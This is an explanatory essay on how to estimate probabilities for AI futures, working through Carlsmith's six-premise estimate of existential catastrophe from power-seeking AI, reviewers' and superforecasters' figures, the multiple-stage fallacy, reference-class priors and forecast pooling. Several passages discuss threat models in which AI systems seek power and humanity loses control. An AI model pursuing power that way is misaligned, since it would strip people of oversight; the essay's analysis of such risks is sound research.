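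He was not very confident in the result. Low estimates for every premise gave a product of about 1%, and high estimates gave about 40%. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He would have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking disasters that don't fit all six premises, such as one where somebody builds an APS system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive.

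In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Changing the fifth premise alone from 40% to 80% would double the product, and he had told one reviewer that he was thinking of raising that number.

### How far the reviewers disagreed

Twelve reviewers made their own estimates, and their overall figures ran from 0.00002% to more than 77%. Two of them, Ben Garfinkel and Daniel Kokotajlo, show how such gaps arise:

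| Premise | Garfinkel | Kokotajlo | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems possible | 30% | 77% | 2.6 |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 1.1 |
| Safe systems much harder to build | 15% | 75% | 5.0 |
| Trillion-dollar damage | 50% | 90% | 1.8 |
| Humanity loses power | 30% | 95% | 3.2 |
| Existential catastrophe | 75% | 98% | 1.3 |
| Product | 0.4% | 44% | 108 |

The two sets of estimates never differ by more than a factor of five on any line, but Kokotajlo's estimate is higher on every line, so their products differ by a factor of more than a hundred. He also gave an overall probability of 65%, well above the 44% he would get by multiplying his six estimates.

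In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith reports that the company Good Judgment put the same questions to superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events. By May 2023, their medians were higher than his on the first three premises (80%, 90% and 58%) and much lower on the last three (25%, 5% and 40%). These medians multiply to about 0.2%, but the superforecasters' median for the catastrophe itself was 1%.

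Part of that gap arises because the product of a group's median probabilities need not equal its median overall forecast. But some individuals' probabilities didn't multiply to their overall forecast either. In the first round, one superforecaster gave the six premises probabilities whose product was 0.4%, but put the overall probability at 15%. Perhaps this person had other routes to disaster in mind, or took the last question to mean something else.

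Carlsmith regards the gap on the last premise, 40% against 95%, as largely a matter of philosophy and ethics rather than of what AI will do, since it depends on how good a future run by such systems would be. That was one reason he moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters. Combining their first five numbers with his sixth gives 0.5%, still a tenth of his original estimate.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

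In August 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He listed six stages that Trump would have to get through and gave him a 50% chance at each. Multiplying the six probabilities gives 1/64, or about 1.6%.

Trump had passed four of the stages when Yudkowsky wrote about the forecast in 2016. By Silver's numbers, he had a 25% chance of passing the remaining two, collecting enough delegates and winning the convention. Prediction markets put his chance at 74%. Yudkowsky called Silver's method the multiple-stage fallacy, in which a forecaster splits an event into many stages, gives each one too low a probability, and so underestimates the probability of the whole event.

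Yudkowsky blamed three errors. One is to multiply the probabilities of the stages without assuming, for each one, that the earlier stages have been passed. A Trump who has won four stages is a stronger candidate than the one Silver imagined in August, and the later odds must reflect that strength. Yudkowsky thinks that even people who know this rule adjust too little, because imagining a surprise changes our minds less than living through it.

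Another error is to forget that the outcome may come about in other ways, though Yudkowsky didn't think this mattered much in Trump's case.

The last is a preference for middling numbers. The market's 74% implies roughly 90% for the delegates and 80% for the convention, and both figures would have seemed too high to anyone who had read about overconfidence. If an event with a true probability of 50% is split into ten equally likely steps, each step needs a probability of about 93%. A forecaster who won't go above 80% on any step will give the event at most an 11% chance.

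Silver later admitted that "we basically got the Republican race wrong" (quoted in Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*). Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose* blames FiveThirtyEight, Silver's website, for sticking to the six-stage theory as evidence for Trump built up, so his mistake may not have been the multiplication. A single upset can't settle which diagnosis is right, and things with a 2% chance do sometimes happen.

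The AI safety researcher Nate Soares made the same complaint about Carlsmith's forecast in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He argued that someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up with a forecast near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two.

Carlsmith anticipated this worry and included a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which also comes to about 5%. The match offers little reassurance because he didn't make the two estimates separately; he says he tried to keep all his versions consistent. Soares made quick, rough estimates of his own for both versions and got 77% with three premises and 69% with six. He took the difference as a sign that he was committing the fallacy too.

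### Premises with a shared cause

Estimating each premise without assuming that the earlier ones are true causes the largest error when several premises share a cause. Suppose the world is one of two kinds, each with a probability of 0.5. Three premises each have a probability of 0.9 in the first kind and 0.1 in the second, and they are independent within each kind.

Each premise then has an overall probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. Someone who multiplies these gets 0.5³ = 0.125. The true probability that all three hold is

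0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 0.365

or nearly three times as much.

The chain rule also gives 0.365, provided each premise's probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true. Once one premise has come true, the probability of the favourable kind of world rises from 0.5 to 0.9, so the next premise has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. After two premises, the favourable kind is almost certain, and the last premise has a probability of 0.89. The product 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89 is 0.365.

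Multiplying the even odds of six such premises as if they were independent gives Silver's 1.6%, but the true probability is 27%. If the first four hold, the chance that the last two also hold is 81%. These worlds are invented and don't model the 2016 primaries, but they show how a forecaster could correctly give each premise even odds and still underestimate the combined probability by a factor of 17.

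If a shared cause makes one premise more likely and the next less likely, multiplying their separate probabilities gives too high an answer. This may be true of some of Carlsmith's premises, because a disaster costing a trillion dollars could frighten governments into acting before anything worse happened.

The reviewers' estimates give very weak evidence that his premises have a shared cause. Six premises make 15 pairs, and 13 of the pairs are positively correlated across the estimates, so a reviewer who gave a high number to one premise usually gave high numbers to the others. The pairs aren't independent, because every premise belongs to five of them, so the evidence is weaker than the 0.4% chance of getting such a lopsided result from 15 separate coin tosses would suggest. Soares had given joint numbers for several premises, so someone had to guess how to divide them, and one reviewer's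 answers were too unclear to use. The result might also have gone unmentioned if it had come out the other way.

These correlations also don't show that any single reviewer multiplied carelessly, because they are measured across reviewers, each of whom was supposed to be giving conditional probabilities already.

When we combine several reviewers' probabilities, the order of averaging and multiplying matters. Suppose we think Garfinkel and Kokotajlo are equally likely to have the right picture. If we multiply each reviewer's probabilities together and then average the two products, we get 22%. If we average their probabilities for each premise and then multiply, we get 7.7%. The lower figure allows for Garfinkel being right about one premise and Kokotajlo about the next, which ignores that each reviewer's answers come from a general outlook on AI.

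In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith suggested making a shared cause its own premise. If Trump's strength as a campaigner drives every stage, the forecaster should ask how likely it is that Trump is a strong campaigner, and then how likely he is to win if he is and if he isn't. For AI, Carlsmith's candidates included very fast progress, a generally incompetent response from society, and Yudkowsky being right about most things. But he doubted that one cause explains everything, since how hard it is to make AI safe seems to have little to do with how soon it arrives.

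### When a forecast really does need many steps

The chain rule is an identity, so no example can disprove it. The fallacy Yudkowsky describes is a set of mistakes in choosing the numbers and the steps, and a forecast can have stages without containing those mistakes.

Carlsmith makes a related point with a prediction that you will win the lottery and shortly afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. Multiplying the probabilities of these steps correctly gives a tiny number, and leaving out steps would make the prediction look more likely than it is. He therefore thinks a forecaster needs some taste in where to divide an argument, because too many premises can make the final probability too low, while too few can hide how many things must happen.

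Some commenters on Yudkowsky's text complained that the label lets a critic dismiss a forecast by pointing to its stages, without showing that any of its numbers are wrong. One recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, used the method all the time. Though only a recollection, this counts against the idea that the method usually fails.

Yudkowsky's worst example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics will work, meaning that doctors will one day revive people frozen at death. Kaufman replied that his probabilities did assume the earlier steps had happened, and that he had left out other routes because he thought them much less likely. He also wanted to see more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy.

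Another commenter partly defended Yudkowsky. Kaufman's cryonics estimate had about 30 steps. If the early steps went well, the commenter argued, the most likely explanation would be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would improve the odds of most later steps. The commenter thought hardly anyone could make that adjustment properly 30 times.

The philosophy blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog had a similar argument with Max Harms, who works on AI safety at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The blogger was reviewing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, and listed five ways in which humanity might escape:

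- nobody builds superintelligent agents (10%)
- ordinary training makes them safe (70%)
- better methods make them safe if ordinary training doesn't (70%)
- people see a near-disaster and shut the systems down (60%)
- the systems turn out to be unable to take over (20%)

The chance that all five escapes fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%. The blogger knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and denied committing it, because he had estimated each probability on the assumption that the earlier escapes had failed. If Trump had passed three stages, he would very probably pass the rest, but people in a world with unsafe AI might still prevent disaster.

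Harms answered that saying "I am conditioning" isn't enough. The blogger had justified some of the doubt by taking an "outside view" of each step, meaning a general modesty about controversial claims. Harms gave an example in which humanity has to survive superintelligence in each of the next hundred years. If we modestly give each year a 99% chance of survival, the chance that humanity dies at some point is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. The modesty that led the blogger to a reassuring number therefore leads to an alarming one when survival requires many steps.

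Harms also named routes that the five stages leave out, such as people using an obedient AI to do something horrific. The blogger had considered misuse but estimated its probability separately, at 8%, so the 2.6% covers only the route through the five stages.

The blogger's weakest estimate is probably the second 70%. If ordinary training had failed to make AI safe, that would suggest the problem is harder than it looked, so we should expect less from better methods too. Lowering this estimate from 70% to 40% doubles the result to 5.2%. Readers may reject the change, but they would then be disagreeing about AI.

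### Adding up too many routes

The opposite error comes from listing ways something could happen. If the ways are mutually exclusive, their probabilities add. Suppose there are ten, each with a true probability of 1%, and a cautious forecaster who dislikes very small numbers gives each 5%. The total comes to 50% when it should be 10%.

Routes that can occur together need a different calculation, which also goes wrong if it ignores a shared cause. For example, the three premises from the two kinds of world could instead be three routes, any one of which is enough. If they were independent, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875. The actual chance is 1 − 0.365 = 0.635, because all the routes tend to fail together in the unfavourable kind of world.

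People rarely write this calculation down, and more often say that there are many paths to the singularity, so one will surely work. This argument is easy to make with Vinge's four routes to superhuman minds. If each has a 30% chance of working and they are independent, the chance that at least one works is 76%. But a long war or a collapse in research funding could stop all four, and this shared risk makes the chance lower.

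Soares noticed that the same pull affected Carlsmith's check of his own work. Carlsmith had restated his argument as six ways in which things could turn out fine, and got about 95%. That is the complement of his 5%, since one false premise is enough to break the chain. Soares proposed writing survival as a chain too. It might require at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy technical problem (75%) and a competent research culture (60%), which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival.

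Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive even if not all three hold, so the 22.5% is too low for the same reason that his own 5% might be. Lifland, in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, agreed with Soares that the framing matters. He compared the problem to a board game, where players think about which positions would secure a win. If safety requires that nobody deploy a dangerous system, each additional company or government makes safety harder to achieve. A forecaster who pictures one system going wrong can easily miss this. Lifland's own six probabilities multiplied to 30%, and he put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by any route at 35–40%.

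### A procedure

Suppose Ben wants to estimate the probability that the world economy will be growing by more than 20% a year by 2045. He first writes down a direct estimate, 30%, before he thinks about stages. If he waited until he had multiplied the stages' probabilities together, he would be tempted to make his direct estimate match the product.

Then he chooses a few premises. Each should be something he could doubt while accepting the ones before it, and he folds near-certainties into their neighbours. Carlsmith thinks that about three is the minimum for his own argument, and three is enough for Ben:

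- AI systems can do AI research without people by 2045: 0.8
- supposing that, AI progress becomes several times faster: 0.4
- supposing both, growth passes 20% by 2045: 0.5

For each line, he imagines that the earlier lines have come true and asks what would explain this. If one explanation, such as cheap computing power, keeps coming up, he makes it a premise and works out the rest with and without it. Here he finds no such explanation, and the product of the probabilities is 0.16.

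Ben next adds the other routes to growth above 20%. Robots and software that merely match human workers might speed up growth even if AI progress doesn't accelerate. He gives growth above 20% a probability of 0.1 if AI can do the research but progress stays slow, which adds 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.048. He gives it a probability of 0.01 if AI can't do the research, which adds 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002. The total is 0.21.

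This is well below his direct estimate of 30%, but he shouldn't automatically prefer either number. The 30% may come from a vivid story he read last week, or the 21% from giving the premises middling probabilities. Ben reviews the factors and decides that 0.5 was too cautious, because a world with much faster AI progress would also have much better robots. He raises it to 0.7, and the total becomes 27%. Without such a reason, he should have kept the 0.5 and lowered his direct estimate.

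Last, he writes the case for slow growth as its own chain of premises. If that chain comes to 50%, then with his 27% for fast growth, 23% is unaccounted for, and he has to decide whether he forgot routes to slow growth or underrated fast growth.

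## Where the probability for a contested premise comes from

Ben gave a probability of 0.8 to the premise that AI systems will be able to do AI research without people by 2045. The chain rule can combine that number with others, but Ben has to estimate it first. AI systems have never done this, so he can't count past cases. He can look at how long comparable projects took, extend a trend, build a model, or average other people's estimates.

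### Looking at similar cases

A reference class is a set of past cases that resemble the one we want to predict. To predict how long a new kitchen will take, for example, someone could ask how long other people's kitchens took instead of adding up the days in the builder's plan. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) took this approach to AGI, by which he meant computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and has since heard only how much effort went into the field each year and that nobody has built AGI yet.

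Davidson treats each year of research as a trial, like a toss of a coin whose bias we don't know. Every trial has the same chance of success, p. We start with a spread of possible values for p and shift towards the lower ones whenever a trial fails. Two numbers describe the starting spread. The first-trial probability, 1/N, is the chance of success in the first year. The number of "virtual successes", v, measures how firmly we hold that view, so a larger v means that failures change it more slowly. After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

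1 / (N + n/v)

Suppose v is 1 and you spend ten dry days in an unfamiliar country. If you initially gave rain a 1/2 chance each day, your estimate falls to 1/12. If you started at 1/50, it falls only to 1/60, because you already expected dry days.

The mathematician Laplace's rule of succession, which he meant for cases of complete ignorance, sets N to 2 and v to 1. By the end of 2020, AI research had failed 64 times, so the rule gives AGI a 1/66 chance in 2021. For the chance of AGI by the end of 2036, we multiply the chances of failure in all 16 years, and nearly everything cancels:

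65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81

That leaves 16/81, or about 20%, for success. But the same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and 91% within ten years, which is absurdly high for such an ambitious project. The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of unit. If a trial is a month instead of a year, the 91% becomes 99%.

Davidson therefore prefers a first-trial probability of about 1/300. The chance of failure up to 2036 is then 363/379, so the chance of success is 16/379, or 4.2%. When v is 1, a first-trial probability of 1/N gives even odds of success within N − 1 years, so in 1956 this forecaster would have given AGI even odds of arriving within about three centuries.

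The reference class determines whether 1/300 is reasonable. Davidson considered several, and the formula turns each into a forecast:

| Reference class | First-trial probability | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build, read cautiously | 1/300 | 4.2% |
| The same class, read optimistically | 1/50 | 12% |
| Technologies that transform work and society | below 1/130 | below 7.7% |
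| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | 6.4% |

Davidson thinks the class of ambitious technologies is the most relevant, but his 11 examples are all successes. The data on conjectures are the best, but proving a theorem may have little in common with building AGI. He calls all these arguments fairly weak. His reviewers suggested other classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold, which would presumably give a much lower probability.

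The estimate also depends on what counts as a trial. Davidson's central estimate rises from 4% to 8% if a trial is a fixed percentage increase in the total work done by AI researchers, and to 15% if it is a fixed percentage increase in computing power. Research work and computing power were both growing quickly, so these definitions fit more trials in before 2036. After weighing the different versions, he settled on about 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

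This method is useful against the argument that AGI must be far off because researchers have failed to build it for so long. If someone starts with a yearly chance of 1/300, 64 years of failure lower it only to 1/364. A much lower probability has to come from somewhere else, such as evidence about AI itself.

But the method leaves that evidence out. We can rerun the yearly version at the end of 2026, assuming AGI has not arrived. With 70 failures and ten years left, the probability of AGI by 2036 falls from 4.2% to 10/379, or 2.6%. AI improved greatly in the six added years, but the model counts them only as six more failures. Davidson intended his result as a starting point, to be adjusted for other evidence.

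### Extending a trend

Trends use some of the evidence that Davidson leaves out. Suppose the longest software task that AI can complete takes a person four hours. Ben wants the probability that within 28 months AI will complete one that takes a working month, or about 160 hours. If the length doubles every seven months, it will double four times and reach 64 hours. If it doubles every four months, it will double seven times and reach 512. Only the faster trend passes 160 hours, so Ben's probability depends on how he divides his confidence among the possibilities. If he puts 30% on the faster trend, 60% on the slower one and 10% on a stall, his answer is 30%.

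The writer Benjamin Todd faced this choice in early 2025, when it was unclear whether a faster trend that had begun in 2024 would last. Todd (2026) explains in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, and that progress then followed the new one. He also mistakenly treated a rise in test scores from 2% to 4% as equivalent to one from 10% to 12%. If scores grow by a constant percentage, it is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%.

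It helps to ask what keeps a trend going before using it to forecast. Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012) distinguishes grind (steady work and money) from insight (new ideas). People are fairly good at predicting grind, and even video game release dates are seldom wildly wrong. People are much worse at predicting insight, and mathematicians rarely try to say when someone will solve a major problem. Many forecasters have argued that AI will match people once computers reach some level of power, often one based on the brain. That follows only if no new insight is needed, which they often failed to show.

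Armstrong and Sotala also suggest asking whether the trend would have survived if history had gone slightly differently. They thought Moore's law needed little more than a market economy and no great catastrophe. Ben could ask whether AI's task lengths would have grown as fast if companies had not kept spending more on computing power. If he thinks not, his forecast needs a premise about future spending.

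A growth model replaces the curve with equations about the causes of growth, so it can predict that a trend will change. But its forecast may depend on a single input. In Nordhaus's model, growth keeps speeding up if the elasticity of substitution is above 1 and does not if it is below 1. If a forecaster is 40% sure that it is above 1, the model gives a 40% chance of a singularity, so the forecaster has to estimate that probability before using the model.

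### Averaging people's judgements

Ben could also take Ana's opinion into account by averaging her 80% for the singularity with his 10%. The arithmetic mean is 45%. The usual alternative is the geometric mean of the odds, which for two people is the square root of the product of their odds. Ana's odds are 4 and Ben's are 1/9, so the geometric mean is the square root of 4/9, or 2/3, which corresponds to a probability of 40%.

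The methods' results differ far more when somebody gives an extreme answer. If two people answer 50% and 0.1%, the arithmetic mean is 25% and the geometric mean of the odds gives about 3%. A single answer of 0% makes the geometric result 0, whatever the other answers are.

Each method suits a different view of the disagreement. The geometric mean of the odds suits the view that the forecasts are rough readings of the same evidence. It also gives the same result whether we pool before or after updating on new evidence. Evidence that is five times as likely if the singularity is coming raises Ana's probability to 95% and Ben's to 36%, as before. The geometric mean of their odds also rises fivefold, from 2/3 to 10/3.

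When we take the arithmetic mean, we treat Ana and Ben as rival hypotheses, one of which is right. After the same evidence, the simple average of their probabilities is 65%, but updating their earlier average of 45% directly gives 80%. The results differ because the evidence should also change how much we trust each of them. Suppose the evidence had a 50% chance of appearing if the singularity is coming and a 10% chance if it isn't. Ana then gave it a 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 42% chance of appearing, and Ben only 14%. If we trusted them equally before, we should now trust Ana three times as much as Ben. Weighting their updated probabilities accordingly gives 0.75 × 95% + 0.25 × 36% = 80%.

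Pooling works less well when whole groups disagree. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters predicted advanced AI would arrive in 2060, while experts predicted 2046. The organisers couldn't wait decades for the results, so they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. This encourages careful work, but it can't show which group is right. Anyone who averages the two dates still has to decide how much to trust each group.

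### When one number seems too exact

Ben may feel that "0.8" is more precise than his knowledge justifies. He could report a range instead, such as 0.6 to 0.9, but then he has to say what the range covers. Carlsmith's central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. Nielsen's ranges cover what different reasonable people might think, and Davidson's range of 1% to 18% covers different choices of inputs.

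Ben could also give a distribution over the probability. Say he puts two-thirds on AI research being mostly engineering and one-third on its needing rare insights. He gives the premise a 0.95 chance in the first case and a 0.5 chance in the second, for an average of 0.8. Only the average matters for a single bet on the premise, so his fair price for a $1 ticket is 80 cents. The spread matters when he expects to learn more, because finding out that the work is mostly engineering would raise his probability to 0.95.

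The source of a probability also matters when the same unknown affects several events. A fair coin has a 1/4 chance of landing heads twice in a row. If we know nothing about a coin's bias and consider every value equally likely, the chance is 1/3, although we would give either coin a 1/2 chance of heads on the first toss.

A distribution still has an exact average, so it won't satisfy someone who objects to exactness. They could instead use a set of probabilities, such as everything from 0.5 to 0.9, without weighting them. Ben would then buy the ticket below 50 cents, sell it above 90, and otherwise decline to trade. The set expresses his ignorance honestly, but he can't always decline to choose. If he is considering a career that makes sense only when the probability is above 0.7, it makes sense for some values in his set but not for others. To decide, he needs a further rule, such as preparing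 for the worst case in the set, and different rules can lead to different choices.

### The mean and the median of a product

When we multiply uncertain probabilities, the median of the product can be far below its mean. Suppose Ben thinks each of two premises has a probability of either 0.1 or 0.9, with even odds and independently of the other. The product is equally likely to be 0.01, 0.09, 0.09 or 0.81, so its median is 0.09 and its mean is 0.25. Most of the products are small because no probability exceeds 1, so a high factor can't make up for a low one.

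*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, by the health economist Bates, applied this idea to AI risk. Bates asked 42 people interested in the subject about six steps, similar to Carlsmith's premises, that lead from the invention of AGI to a catastrophe caused by AI out of human control. Pooling the answers to each question and multiplying the results gave 18.7%. Bates then simulated 5,000 forecasts by picking one person's answer at random for each step and multiplying the six answers. About half of the forecasts were below 3%, and about one in twenty were 50% or more. The geometric mean of their odds gave 1.6%, which Bates used as the headline figure. Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

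Bates explained in the comments under the forum version, *Dissolving AI Risk*, that the 18.7% came from using the geometric mean of the odds for each step. With arithmetic means, the product is 9.7%. The same survey can yield 18.7%, 9.7%, a median of about 3%, or 1.6%.

Someone who has to act now needs the mean, provided the simulated forecasts fairly represent the possibilities. In the example with two premises, a ticket that pays $1 if both are true is worth 25 cents, its average payout over the four cases. Ben would be wrong to sell it for 10 cents on the grounds that the probability is most likely 0.09 or less. Likewise, someone betting on Bates's catastrophe should use 9.7%.

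Bates mainly argued that a single figure hides the spread of probabilities, which matters if we can learn more before acting. Suppose the $1 is a loss, and insurance against it costs 20 cents. With a 25% chance of loss, Ben should buy the insurance. If he could first find out which of the four cases is true, he would insure only in the 0.81 case. His average cost would then be (20 + 1 + 9 + 9) / 4 = 9.75 cents instead of 20, so the information is worth up to about 10 cents to him. Bates therefore recommended spending more on finding out whether AI risk is high or low.

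The survey may not measure this spread. As one commenter pointed out, two people can both answer 50% for different reasons. One may believe that chance will decide the outcome, as in a coin toss. The other may think the problem is either very easy or very hard, with a 99% or a 1% chance of survival, without knowing which. The survey records the same answer for both, so the spread of answers doesn't show how much the chance of survival varies across possible worlds.

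The simulation also combines one person's optimism about one step with another's pessimism about the next. Bates acknowledged that the method fails when the steps are correlated. When the 42 people gave an overall probability directly, their average was 23%, far above the 1.6%. The low figure also comes partly from multiplying six probabilities. Six independent random numbers, drawn uniformly from between 10% and 90% with no information about AI, have an average product of about 1.6%.

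### Are these numbers just guesses?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that these probabilities are guesses that look like measurements. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire from past fires, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of motion. For human extinction caused by AI, they see neither a suitable reference class nor an established theory.

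Commenters on Nielsen's post about the singularity made similar complaints. One wrote that we have no scientific definition of intelligence and no way to measure it beyond the human range, so we might as well calculate how many angels can dance on the head of a pin. Another thought that an honest range that allowed for doubt about the inputs might run from 0.0001% to 99%, meaning "maybe it will happen, maybe it won't". But the same person ended by calling the probability "high" for the next 20 years.

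That slip illustrates the usual reply that people who refuse to give a number still rely on one. *A case for nuanced risk assessment* points out that everyone makes claims about the future, whether or not they call them forecasts. Suppose a city can spend $1 million on preparations that would save it $50 million if some premise came true. A council that declines because nobody can know the probability is acting as if it were below 2%. Writing the number down at least lets other people challenge it.

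But the reply doesn't justify much precision. The council only has to decide whether the probability is above 2%, so it can ignore an argument about whether it is 10% or 30%. It might also have refused because it lacked money, not because of any belief. Davidson considers anything beyond one significant figure in his results meaningless. Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint is strongest when a decision depends on a small difference, such as 4% versus 8%, that comes entirely from the choice of reference class.

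### Teapots in space

Nielsen guarded against overconfidence with the rule that a very low or very high probability requires special insight. One reader objected that this seems to allow respectable probabilities for all sorts of "tea-cups in the sky", because we lack information about them too. The reader was alluding to Bertrand Russell's teapot, an imaginary object in space that nobody can prove isn't there.

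Nielsen replied that the probability depends on what we know about how the object could have got there. Astronauts may take a few personal belongings with them, so he thought it very unlikely that a tea-cup had orbited the Earth, but more likely than one in a million. Very few spacecraft could have carried a teapot to Saturn, and engineers control the weight of these craft so tightly that they would have noticed it before launch, or later when the craft adjusted its position. Nielsen therefore considered the teapot a worse bet than a lottery ticket.

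So ordinary knowledge gives us the insight needed to assign Russell's teapot a tiny probability. But the rule fails for other claims. Nobody has a deep insight that excludes 2030, or any other year through 2040, as the year the singularity will begin. The rule would therefore give each of these eleven claims at least 10%, for a total of at least 110%, but the total can't exceed 100%. Ignorance is a good reason to give a specific claim a *low* probability, because it has many alternatives.

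The claim that human-level AI will arrive within a hundred years is much broader, because it covers any date in the century and any method. There are also positive reasons to take it seriously. Many well-funded people are trying to build such machines, and brains show that human-level intelligence is physically possible. These reasons, rather than our ignorance, support Nielsen's lower limit of 0.1.

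Davidson offers a useful check against assigning too high a probability to too many claims. He supposed that in 2020 scientific fields were trying to build ten transformative technologies, and that the expected number of successes within a decade was below 0.5. The first-trial probability for a typical one then has to be below about 1/100. The same check applies to unsupported claims like Russell's teapot, since someone who gives 10% to each of a thousand such claims should expect a hundred of them to be true.

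### How AI forecasts have turned out

Armstrong and Sotala studied 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. They reduced each of these dates to a single year. The years varied widely, and 34 of the predictions put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years away. Only 12 of the 55 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala could check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so the data did not support the joke that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from dying.

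Their best-known result, that they could not distinguish experts' predictions from those of non-experts, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* on the AI Impacts blog, traced it to a spreadsheet error and explained that the public dataset did not divide people into experts and non-experts. Sotala (2016) confirmed the error in a post with the same title and blamed a misunderstanding about what the data meant. The clustering does not depend on who counts as an expert, but we can't use the study to argue that expertise is worthless.

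Many people concluded from this history that AI is always overhyped, a view that Muehlhauser (2016) set out to examine. Recent forecasts have mostly erred in the other direction. In October 2026, Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, who expected more than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
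| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median AI researcher) | OpenAI announced a solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026 |

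The last forecast comes from AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, whose results had not appeared by May 2026 but are now available. Todd had put the chance of such a solution by December 2027 at only 7%. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

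Other evidence is more mixed. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecaster in a survey for 2025 expected a FrontierMath score of 40% by year's end, and the actual score was 40.7%. The same survey's forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was 20 percentage points too low. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed 352 AI scientists' predictions from 2016 about 32 milestones and concluded that, overall, they had got the pace of progress "just right".

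The recent record gives Ben some reason to raise his 0.8, since that premise is about what AI will be able to do. But the four large misses are weaker evidence than they seem, because most of them share a cause. Forecasters did not expect the faster trend to last, so their forecasts for mathematics, programming and revenue were all too low. The evidence is also weaker because Todd chose which forecasts to examine and could only score those with near deadlines.

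The record of past forecasts doesn't support raising the probability of every premise. Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right. Their underestimates of AI test scores are therefore no reason to raise the probability of Ben's premise that growth will pass 20% a year.

We could also use the record to decide whom to trust, as we did with Ana and Ben. Suppose superforecasters give some premise 10% and company leaders give it 60%. If we trust them equally, the pooled figure is 35%. If the leaders had given the outcomes so far four times the probability that the superforecasters did, we would trust the leaders four times as much, and the pooled figure would be 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 60% = 50%. But this assumes that being right about next year's test scores makes someone a better judge of the premise, which is least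 certain when the premise is about events unlike any we have seen.

Conditional premises are even harder to test. Ben gave a probability of 0.4 that AI progress would become several times faster if AI systems could do AI research without people. Nobody can score that forecast unless AI systems gain that ability. In the meantime, Ben has to rely on evidence about parts of the process, such as how much of the research AI already does and how much each improvement helps with the next one.

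## A worked case: will AI that improves AI speed up without limit?

Ben gave a probability of 0.4 to the premise that AI progress becomes several times faster once AI systems can do AI research without people. This could happen in two ways. Progress could jump to a higher speed, because a company can run far more AI researchers than it could hire human ones. Or progress could keep accelerating, because each improvement in AI helps to make the next one. Most of the argument over the intelligence explosion is about the second.

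Ana and Ben therefore write a narrower premise: if AI systems do all AI research and nobody adds chips, each of the next five doublings in the level of AI software will take less time than the one before. With the chips fixed, extra spending on hardware can't cause any acceleration. Ben gives this premise 0.4 as well.

### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rewrote Good's argument as a list of premises, so that opponents would have to say which one they reject. He used "AI" for systems at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for systems more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" systems are as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument goes:

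1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Every line also includes the condition "absent defeaters". By "defeaters", Chalmers meant disasters, unwillingness to build such systems, and active prevention.

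He supported the first premise partly by arguing that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to emulate it. For the second, he argued that people will probably build AI by a method they can extend to produce more intelligent systems. Machine learning is such a method because engineers can improve the learning algorithm and train for longer, whereas parents can't have more intelligent children by getting better at conceiving them.

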